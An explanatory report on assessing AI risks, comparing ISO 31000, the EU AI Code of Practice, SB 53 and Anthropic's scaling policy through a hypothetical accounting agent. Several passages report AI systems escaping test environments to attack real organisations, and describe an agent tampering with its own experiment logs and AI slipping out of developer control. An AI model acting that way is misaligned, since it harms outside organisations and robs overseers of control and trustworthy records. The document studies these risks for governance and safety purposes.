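# Assessing AI research for job displacement, economic disruption and existential risk

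## What a risk assessment is and the three risks in question

A risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out what harm an activity could do, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and whether it is acceptable. Banks, airlines, nuclear operators and biology laboratories routinely make such assessments, and governments and researchers now ask the same of the people who build advanced AI. Three of the harms they raise are very different in kind: AI could take people's jobs, disrupt a whole economy, and end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Economists can count jobs, if imperfectly, but humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to count.

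A hypothetical example shows how the three risks differ. A company plans to build an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to work towards a goal over many steps with little or no supervision. The agent can do several days of accounting work alone, from matching payments to invoices to drafting the year-end accounts. It can also write and run the machine-learning experiments from which researchers learn how to build better AI. Accounting firms that buy the agent may need fewer bookkeepers and may stop hiring trainees. If firms in many office trades adopt similar agents within a few years, wages and consumer spending could fall well beyond accounting, even while profits rise. If the agent's experiments speed up AI research, far more capable systems could arrive before anyone knows how to control them.

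### The terms

Existential risk is often linked to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, use the term for AI that does as well as or better than people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with input from more than 100 experts, use a stricter definition that requires all or almost all cognitive tasks. The accounting agent, with its two trades, meets neither definition but still bears on all three risks, so an assessor has no reason to wait for AGI before starting.

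A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a tank of chlorine or an AI model's skill at finding security holes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats a model's capabilities as hazards because the same skill can be used for good or bad ends. Chin then traces each risk from the hazard, through an event, to its consequence. In one example, the hazard is a model's expert knowledge of pathogens, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

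Risk has two common definitions. The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The ISO definition depends on whose objectives count. If the accounting agent puts another firm's bookkeepers out of work, its maker has missed none of its own objectives and may have met several. The standard does tell decision makers to consider consequences for outsiders, but a company that reads it narrowly can assess its business risk and leave out most of the public's worries. The second definition avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to anyone's objectives.

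Definitions of catastrophic risk vary. Koessler and Schuett use the term loosely for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order, and they include existential risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates the two by whether humanity can eventually recover, and calls a catastrophe existential if humanity never regains its full potential. Laws and company policies use still other definitions.

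Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists four forms it could take: humanity dies out early; it survives but stagnates permanently, never coming near the technology it could have had; it reaches that technology in a hopelessly flawed form; or it reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a shorter list for AI: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but have lost any real say over civilisation's direction.

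Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction can count as a catastrophe. The concept of existential catastrophe also involves a value judgement, as Bostrom acknowledges, because someone has to decide what makes a future "flawed". Two assessors could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe.

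Bostrom borrows an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why existential risk should be distinguished from disasters that kill millions. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because survivors of the first could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. The argument depends on giving weight to people who do not yet exist. A reader who gives them none will see a smaller difference, though the permanence of the loss still changes how anyone can manage the risk.

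### The three steps, and what follows them

ISO 31000 divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. It is a general framework for any organisation, and it is guidance only, so companies cannot be certified to it. A third edition, now in draft, will replace the 2018 text.

Before the first step, the organisation decides what it is assessing and sets its risk criteria, which state how much risk it may take and of what type. The order matters because an organisation that picks its criteria after seeing the results can approve almost anything.

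Identification means finding and describing the risks, including those whose sources the organisation does not control. For the accounting agent, the risks might include a fall in trainee hiring, clients using the agent to hide fraud, and the agent tampering with the logs of its own experiments.

Analysis examines the causes, consequences and likelihood of each of these, and how well existing controls work. According to the standard, highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, which is most troublesome when the consequences are severe. The standard recommends combining several techniques, which is sensible but does not produce a measurement if all of them lack data.

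In evaluation, the organisation compares the results with its criteria. It may decide to do nothing more, keep its existing controls, study the risk further, consider new measures, or reconsider its objectives. The last option is easy to forget but may be the important one for an AI company, which might decide that its agent should do accounts and not run experiments at all.

Treatment, the standard's word for acting on a risk, follows evaluation and is not part of the assessment. The company can avoid the risk by not starting or not continuing the work. It can also remove the source, make the harm less likely or less severe, share the risk through insurance or contracts, keep it by informed decision, or take on more risk to pursue an opportunity. For example, requiring a person to approve each machine-learning experiment would make one kind of harm less likely, and paying to retrain bookkeepers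 would make another less severe. The company then decides whether the residual risk, the part that remains, is acceptable, and treats the risk further if it is not. Treatments can fail or introduce new risks.

Koessler and Schuett apply these steps to companies that aim to build AGI. They want a company to assess risks before it trains a model and again before it releases the model. They cite a survey of 51 experts from such companies, universities and civil society, in which 98 per cent agreed that the companies should assess risks before deployment and 94 per cent before training. It is easy to agree to this in a survey. Koessler and Schuett add that a company also needs structures to ensure that the results affect its decisions.

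### An equation for risk, and where it breaks

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, break down the risk from a single hazard like this:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here covers how severe and how common the danger is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The equation is notional. The multiplication signs show only that the factors interact, so the equation is more useful for prompting ideas than for calculating risk.

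A company planning a chemical plant can reduce the hazard from a leak by choosing less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building the plant far from any town, and reduce its workers' vulnerability by giving them protective clothing. Each measure helps even if the other two factors stay the same.

The same breakdown works tolerably well for the accounting agent and jobs. The hazard is the agent's ability to do bookkeeping cheaply. Exposure depends on how many people do that work for employers likely to buy the agent, and vulnerability on things like savings and the chance of finding other work. (Economists use "exposure" in a narrower sense, for the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and that share is not a forecast of job loss.)

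Hendrycks and Mazeika then extend the equation by dividing by "ability to cope". This makes sense for ordinary accidents. A leak does less lasting damage in a town with a trained fire brigade and a good hospital, and a job loss does less in a country with generous unemployment benefits. But they write that humanity's ability to cope may be zero after losing control of a powerful AI system. Existential losses are permanent by definition, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude from the equation that the risk is "limitlessly great".

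This last step does not work because division by zero has no answer. The most one can say is that the result grows without limit as the divisor shrinks towards zero. An infinite risk is also no use to an assessor, because it hides differences in the hazard. If the company halved the hazard, the risk would still be infinite, and the safeguard would appear to have achieved nothing. A project with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity would rank level with one that has a one-in-ten chance. The equation cannot yield a magnitude anyway, because its signs stand only for interaction.

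A few lines later, Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a better tool, nines of reliability. A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has one nine, and a system that succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time has four. A success probability *p* gives −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold, which is worthwhile even when the failure would be permanent. Anyone who hopes to reduce existential risk has to treat it as finite and reducible, and counting nines does this.

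Sienicki and Sienicki treat recovery as a separate step. They consider how likely humanity is, after a catastrophe, to fail to preserve or rebuild what it needs. They give no figures, but suppose for illustration that a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and that recovery would fail in 1 case out of 10. The chance of a permanent loss by this route is then 1 in 10,000, and better preparation that halves the chance of failed recovery lowers it to 1 in 20,000. The method therefore counts the benefit of recovery work without using infinite values. It does not cover every route to permanent loss, because humanity could be permanently disempowered without a disaster happening first.

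A permanent loss still breaks the cycle of treatment and review, because ISO 31000 relies on an organisation learning from experience and doing better next time. Bostrom argues that observing a failure, limiting the damage and improving defences cannot work where nobody gets to learn from the failure, so precautions have to be good enough the first time. He also concedes that fear of speculative threats can serve as an excuse for aggression or for restricting civil liberties, and that bad precautions can leave the world less safe.

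### How the three risks differ

| | Job displacement | Economic disruption | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data exist | Records of employment, hiring and pay; AI's part in the changes is hard to isolate | Statistics on output, wages, AI adoption and inequality; earlier technologies as a rough guide | No past cases; experiments, incidents, theory and expert judgement |
| How fast the harm arrives | As fast as employers adopt AI, often first as jobs that nobody fills | Probably over years; faster if AI improves quickly across many trades | Disputed: suddenly, or by gradual loss of human influence |
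| Whether it can be reversed | Often, though some workers never regain their former pay | At least partly, if policy responds and new work appears | No, by definition |
| Who bears it | Workers in the affected occupations, perhaps beginners most | Most households, unevenly within and between countries | Everyone alive and all later generations |
| Who can prevent it | Employers, developers and governments | Mainly governments, through tax, benefits and competition policy | Developers and governments together; one that refuses can undo the work of the rest |

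Job displacement is in one way easy to assess, because job losses are common and statistical offices count them. It is harder to tell whether AI caused them. An accounting firm that hires fewer trainees this year may have bought an AI agent, but it may also have lost clients or moved the work abroad. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, report two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no link between AI and overall employment. They also report several studies that found falling employment since late 2022 among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. These findings are compatible, since a fall among beginners in a few occupations can disappear in a national total, but neither set of studies settles how much of the fall AI caused.

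Bengio and colleagues note that earlier waves of automation brought hardship to displaced workers but, in the longer term, strong wage gains for many others. Some economists doubt this pattern would hold if AI outperformed people at nearly all tasks, because any new work might also go to AI. Judging whether economic disruption is reversible therefore requires a forecast about AI that past data cannot provide.

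The evidence on existential catastrophe concerns at most the early steps toward it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not bring about a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. They also noted that AI's growing ability to automate AI research could bring such a situation closer, which makes the agent's machine-learning experiments relevant to this risk. By November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) could cite documented cases in which leading models had crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems. Those cases make the first step much harder to dismiss, but they provide little evidence about the later ones. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that separate arguments are needed to show that the harm spreads, that people fail to stop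 it, and that recovery fails too. Experts still disagree widely about how likely the whole sequence is.

Incentives also differ. The maker of the accounting agent can expect some bad press if its product eliminates a town's office jobs. Safety from extinction, by contrast, is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. Bostrom argues that markets tend to supply too little of such goods, and that even a large country captures only a small part of the benefit, since most of it would go to people in other countries and people not yet born.

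The three risks in the table are connected. Chin gives the example of mass unemployment leading to political instability and then to a breakdown of society, a second-order effect that risk studies often neglect. Delegating work to AI can also connect the risks. A firm that delegates its bookkeeping to an AI agent can reverse that decision as long as it still employs people who can read the books and take over the work. If institutions everywhere lost that ability, in government and finance as well as bookkeeping, job displacement could lead to the permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, without any single disaster.

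## Which risks AI researchers and companies are asked to assess

Researchers, lawmakers and AI companies have all asked for the risks of AI to be assessed. Nearly all of their requests cover catastrophic risk. Some are worded broadly enough to include job displacement, but neither the EU's nor California's rules for advanced models require developers to estimate how many people their products will put out of work.

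### A principle and a survey

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements that researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017. One of them, the Risks Principle, calls for planning for and reducing AI's risks, especially catastrophic and existential ones, with effort "commensurate with their expected impact". This wording covers any risk from AI, including job loss, but the principle doesn't specify who must act or by when.

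Conn (2017) asked six AI researchers and philosophers about the principle in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University objected to the word "commensurate". He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had only a 0.000001 per cent chance of happening, and worried that the huge stakes would dominate any calculation of expected impact. If it killed all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be 80 deaths, fewer than many ordinary hazards cause. If a trillion future people are also counted, the expected toll rises to about 10,000. The effort the principle demands therefore depends heavily on whether people not yet born count, which the principle does not specify.

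Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a different complaint. He thought attention should go where it is most useful, which may be to a smaller risk if nobody can make progress on the larger one. This is a good rule for spending money on safeguards, but it works less well for assessment, because people usually have to examine a risk before they know whether they can reduce it.

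Dan Weld of the University of Washington endorsed the principle but disliked its implication that AI has a significant chance of ending humanity. He thought the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy and its power to act. An automated trading system at Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, a far more intelligent program that plays the board game Go, could not hurt anyone. By this reasoning, an accounting agent that can make payments deserves careful assessment even if it is far from AGI.

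Koessler and Schuett cite an expert survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 92 experts a list of 50 things that companies trying to build AGI might do, and 51 replied. Nearly all respondents wanted risk assessments both before training and before deployment.

This support is less impressive because the respondents agreed with almost everything. A majority backed 49 of the 50 practices, and only 4.5 per cent of all ratings expressed disagreement. Schuett and colleagues invited people partly for their expertise and partly for their availability, so the sample does not represent AI researchers in general. Employees of the AI companies were more supportive on average than academics, which is mildly encouraging.

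Support was weaker for some practices that would involve outsiders. Notifying affected parties was among the five least popular items, and 22 per cent of respondents said they did not know. Affected parties would seem to include bookkeepers whose work an AI agent might take over. Agreeing that companies should assess risks does not settle which risks to assess.

### The EU's list

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, turned risk assessment from a request into a legal duty for a small group of companies. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

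A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. It lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

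In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lay down a process with four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that come from the model.
2. Analyse each of them.
3. Decide whether they are acceptable, by criteria that the company sets out in advance.
4. If they are not acceptable, add safeguards and start again from step 1.

This is close to the sequence in ISO 31000, with treatment added as the last step. The main difference lies in identification, where the Code takes part of the choice away from the company. Every signatory has to assess four specified risks:

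- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power grids.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

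The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. When signatories compile their list of risks, they must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, privacy, the environment, "economic security" and "concentration of power". The company therefore has to consider economic disruption, but it may conclude that this is not a systemic risk of the model and assess it no further.

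"Economic security" is also vague. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, about a draft of the Code, quotes a passage that mentions "public and economic security". The term could mean the security of a country's supplies or of a household's income, so a company that would rather not study unemployment can choose the first reading.

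Even on the second reading, job displacement counts as a systemic risk under the Code only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Mass displacement of office workers could plausibly meet the last two conditions, but the first is harder to meet. The risk is specific to the newest models if only they can do several days of accounting work unaided. If cheaper and older models can already replace most bookkeepers, the condition is not met, and the provider of the newest model has a reason to leave job displacement out of its assessment.

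According to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, an earlier draft also required companies to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The final version moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the examples, which also include economic security.

### Two definitions of catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) takes a narrower approach. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious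 crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Gradual job loss does not meet this definition because it does not happen in a single incident, lost wages are not damage to property, and doing someone's accounts is not on the list of conduct. If AI agents put a million bookkeepers out of work and each lost $30,000 a year, for example, the total loss would be $30 billion a year, 30 times the threshold. The definition still would not cover it, though it would cover a theft of just over $1 billion by an agent that had escaped its developer's control.

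Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines catastrophic risk more loosely in its voluntary rules. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies the term to the worst harms that advanced AI could do, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It doesn't specify a death toll or a sum of money, or require that the harm come from a single incident. The company says it uses the term in its plain meaning and handles laws like SB 53 in separate documents.

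Unemployment severe enough to destabilise economies around the world could therefore count, even if it built up over years, but a steady fall in accounting jobs would not. In practice, the policy's list of specific threats matters more than its definition. Anthropic promises to analyse at least the listed threats, which are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with bad goals, and the automation of research. It could add an economic threat but has not promised to, and it leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

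A regulator can check a company's work against the numbers in SB 53's definition, but that definition excludes slow or diffuse harms, however large they grow. Anthropic's definition can include such harms, but outsiders would struggle to show that the company had wrongly left one out.

### What to assess, and when

Assessors also have to choose what to assess, and the choice affects which risks they can see. The smallest unit in common use is a single paper. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98 per cent of respondents favoured internal review before publication. Review has to happen by then because nobody can take back a published method, but the method's effects depend on how other people use it, and the reviewer has little evidence about that.

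A company can still cancel a training run after assessing it, but the model does not exist yet, so the assessor has to rely on forecasts and tests of earlier models. Once training is over, the company can test the model itself, which is the main object of assessment under the EU Code. The Code treats all versions of a model together, including advanced versions with few or no safeguards. It does not apply to finished products built around models, but the provider must take into account foreseeable uses of the model in such products.

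Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the risks of the company's "models and actions" on a given date, including some models that it uses only internally. Including the company's actions makes sense if the danger comes from how it uses AI, for instance by letting it run most of the research on the next model, because a test of one model in isolation could easily miss that.

The broadest assessments cover the whole AI industry. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic has dropped that approach, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for every developer.

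The argument has some merit, since catastrophic risk does depend on many companies. But it also lets each company call its own contribution small while the total keeps growing. Anthropic has partly anticipated this objection. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, and its board and a separate trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. The maker of the accounting agent can make the same excuse about jobs, saying that a rival's agent would have replaced the bookkeepers anyway. That may be true, so an estimate of total job losses has to cover all the agents on the market.

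The EU Code requires companies to complete the full four-step process at least before they put a model on the market. They must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points such as reaching a given amount of computing power or expanding to a wider group of users. Once the model is on the market, companies must review their overall framework at least every 12 months, and sooner after certain serious incidents.

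Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each new model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The model could therefore be in use for weeks before outsiders see the analysis. Neither set of rules always requires a full assessment before training, although nearly all the experts in the 2023 survey wanted one.

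### Does EU law cover internal testing?

Some of the most dangerous work on an AI model may happen before it goes on the market. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before then, but not testing in real-world conditions. The article does not specify what happens when a test meant to stay in the laboratory accidentally reaches the real world.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same year that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The journalist Joana Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

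The Commission maintains that the Act applies, but its representatives have given different accounts of when. It told Joana Soares that providers' duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an unnamed official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The spokesman Thomas Regnier similarly says in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU market.

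Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the EU AI Act, argue that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Joana Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, centred on when a company places something on the market, which makes it awkward to apply to a model that was never put on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that even models that are never released may fall under the Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

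Under the official's narrower answer, the duty to assess would begin only when a model escapes, which is too late to prevent the escape. A regulator could still ask afterwards whether the company had properly assessed its test environment, and the Commission may be preparing to do so. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

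The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies. A company found in breach can be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

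### The rules applied to the accounting agent

The risks that the maker of the accounting agent has to assess depend first on where its model came from. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives the EU's rough thresholds, measured in arithmetic operations used in training. A model that generates text, images, audio or video generally counts as general-purpose above 10²³ operations, and may also count as posing systemic risk above 10²⁵. SB 53 applies from 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

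Suppose the company has revenue above that threshold, trains its own model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, sells the agent in Europe and California, signs the EU Code, and adopts a policy like Anthropic's. The table shows what it must, may and need not assess. Every "must" under SB 53 covers only single incidents above the law's thresholds for injury or damage, and every "must" in the last column is a promise that the company could later amend.

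| Possible harm | EU Code | SB 53 | Policy like Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Must | Must | Must, for chemical and biological weapons |
| Loss of control, including through the agent's machine-learning experiments | Must | Must | Must |
| Cyberattacks | Must | Must, if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight | May |
| Manipulation of large populations or powerful people | Must | Need not | May |
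| Disruption of the whole economy | Must consider; may then set aside as not systemic | Need not | May |
| Fewer jobs for bookkeepers and trainees | May | Need not | Need not |

The agent's research ability gets much more attention than its accounting ability. The EU Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and Anthropic's policy has a threshold for it. The accounting work matters under these rules mainly because it gives the agent access to money and clients' computer systems.

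The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, including AI that helps make decisions about workers, such as whom to hire, promote or dismiss. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the duties under these rules begin. The rules would cover a system that chose which bookkeeper to dismiss, but they would not cover an agent merely because it left the firm with no need for bookkeepers.

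Suppose instead that the company buys access to another developer's model and adapts it for accounting. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 7 × 10²⁵. An adaptation that took 10²⁴ operations would use only 0.5 per cent of the original computing power, so the company would not become a provider.

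The company would then have no duty under the Code to assess even the four specified risks. That duty would stay with the developer of the original model, which must consider foreseeable uses but may know little about accounting firms or the permissions they give the agent. The company knows these things but would have to assess only what other laws and its customers require.

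## Questions a researcher can ask about a single project

The EU Code and SB 53 apply to developers of the largest models, so they don't require most AI researchers to consider what their work could lead to. Several groups have written questions for these researchers to answer before they start a project or publish it. One person can write the answers, which are far shorter than a company's risk report. Some conferences and funders require these answers for publication or a grant.

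### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika, who proposed the risk equation, also designed the X-Risk Sheet, a set of 15 questions about how a paper affects existential risk. They wrote it for safety researchers, so it starts with how the work is supposed to reduce that risk, but anyone can try to fill it in.

The table does this for two invented projects, the accounting agent and a log monitor that an engineer at the same company wants to build. The monitor would read the records of the agent's experiments and raise an alarm if the agent seemed to have altered them. All the answers are illustrative. Questions 5 to 8 and 11 to 14 are tick-boxes on the sheet. A tick, shown here as "yes", is a reason for doubt, though no single answer settles the matter.

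| Question, in short | Accounting agent | Log monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How is the work meant to reduce existential risk? | It isn't | By exposing an agent that hides what it did |
| 2. Which hazards or failures does it affect directly? | Makes loss of control more likely, through faster AI research | Deception by AI systems |
| 3. Which indirect factors does it affect? | Puts pressure on rivals to release similar agents | Better monitoring and incident reports |
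| 4. In what scenario could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life? | None; the benefits are economic | Staff halt a dangerous experiment that a future agent tried to conceal |
| 5. Are the results fragile, or untested on leading models? | No | Yes, until the engineer tests it on the strongest agents |
| 6. Is it implausible that a machine could ever far outperform people at the task? | No | No |
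| 7. Does it depend heavily on human reliability? | Yes, accountants must catch its errors | Yes, someone must act on the alarm |
| 8. Does it trade off strongly against capability or profit? | No | No, though it slows experiments slightly |
| 9. How does it improve safety more than general capabilities? | It doesn't | It detects tampering and does little else |
| 10. How could it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | Its experiments could produce stronger AI | Managers who trust it may supervise the agent less |
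| 11. Does it advance ordinary capabilities tasks? | Yes | No |
| 12. Does it help with general goals such as planning or self-improvement? | Yes | No |
| 13. Does general ability or education strongly predict skill at the task in people? | Yes | Perhaps |
| 14. Does any safety gain come through gains in capability? | Yes | No |
| 15. What else is uncertain? | How much its experiments speed up research | Whether it would catch a new kind of tampering |

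Question 6 is about whether any machine could do the task much better than people. If none could, human-level AI will be able to do it about as well as anything can, and today's special research on it may prove unnecessary. The monitor passes this question because nobody can read millions of log entries unaided. In question 13, people serve as a rough guide to machines. If able or well-educated people tend to be better at a skill, research on that skill may well make AI more capable in general.

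Question 8 is included because companies under competitive pressure are unlikely to adopt a costly safeguard unless regulation requires it. The accounting agent does well on this question because it makes money, but that isn't a point in its favor, since the low cost that helps a safety method spread also helps spread the risks of a dangerous product.

None of the sheet's 15 questions is about jobs. The agent's maker could answer them all honestly without mentioning bookkeepers, so it would need another tool to assess the agent's effect on jobs.

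Hendrycks and Mazeika include five completed sheets for published papers, two of which they co-wrote. Some answers are candid about drawbacks, such as the one explaining that researchers who built text games to test whether AI agents behave morally also made a language model generate text more efficiently, which helps capabilities research too. But Hendrycks and Mazeika chose all five papers as examples of work that reduces risk, so a reader never sees a failing sheet.

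### How safety research can backfire

Questions 9 to 14 reflect a worry that safety research can make AI more dangerous by making it more capable. A more intelligent system may avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general ability that is a side effect of safety work.

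Truthfulness is one of their examples. A researcher can make a model more truthful by improving its accuracy, its calibration (how well its confidence matches its success rate) or its honesty. Improving accuracy mostly means making the model know more, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. Training a model on users' preferences has a similar problem, because users prefer smarter models.

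A researcher can test a method by measuring how much it improves a safety score and how much it improves general ability on a standard measure, such as accuracy at classifying images. The method should improve safety by more than general progress would have anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows why both measurements matter. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point on a test of general ability comes with an extra half point on a safety test, which measures how well a model spots altered logs. The current model scores 60 for ability and 70 for safety. Method A raises ability to 70 and safety to 76, while method B leaves ability at 60 and raises safety to 75. Method A has the higher safety score, but the trend predicts a score of 75 at its level of ability, so A adds only one point beyond the trend, while B adds five.

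Hendrycks and Mazeika found that more accurate image classifiers were generally better at detecting unusual inputs. They also found that researchers could improve detection without much gain in accuracy, so the test can separate some methods from others. It works less well where nobody agrees on how to measure safety, and the result depends on which benchmark is used to represent general ability. The test also doesn't measure changes in people's behaviour. The log monitor adds nothing to the agent's abilities, but it could still backfire if managers relied on it and stopped checking the experiments themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to guard against this false sense of security.

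Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study the most serious safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can be studied without them, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. The second point weakens their own test, because a safety paper's small contribution to capabilities matters less if they will advance regardless. The test therefore matters most for work that could speed up the whole field, such as an agent that runs machine-learning experiments.

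### Judging research by scenario

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 areas of research instead of single papers. For each they described a scenario in which the research could help prevent human extinction, pointed to existing work that others could build on, and considered harmful side effects. They did not rank the areas or estimate probabilities, and they called their method "highly rudimentary".

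The scenarios centre on what they call prepotent AI, meaning AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. Such a system need not be generally intelligent. They list five ways in which one that humanity could not survive might come into use:

- Several groups create it between them without coordinating.
- Its developers fail to see how powerful it is.
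- Its developers fail to see that its behaviour is incompatible with human survival.
- It gets out against its developers' wishes.
- Someone releases it on purpose.

They add four social conditions that make these events more likely, including races between developers and the economic displacement of people.

Transparency research, which helps people see how an AI system reaches its decisions, illustrates the method. In the hopeful scenario, developers inspect a powerful system, find that it is dangerous and do not release it. But better inspection tools also let engineers build more complex systems than they could otherwise manage. If the tools then fail on the most powerful systems, humanity is worse off than before.

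Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that software meets a requirement. If researchers publish every check, developers may fix only the faults that those checks can find. Critch and Krueger therefore suggest withholding some checks from the designers of high-stakes systems, as a teacher withholds exam questions from students.

They also separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. A breakthrough that lets one AI system serve one person well may be good research, but companies will soon deploy many copies for many people, perhaps without anyone understanding how the copies interact. The accounting agent raises this problem early, because testing it with one client would miss errors that arise when a supplier's agent writes the invoices and a customer's agent approves them.

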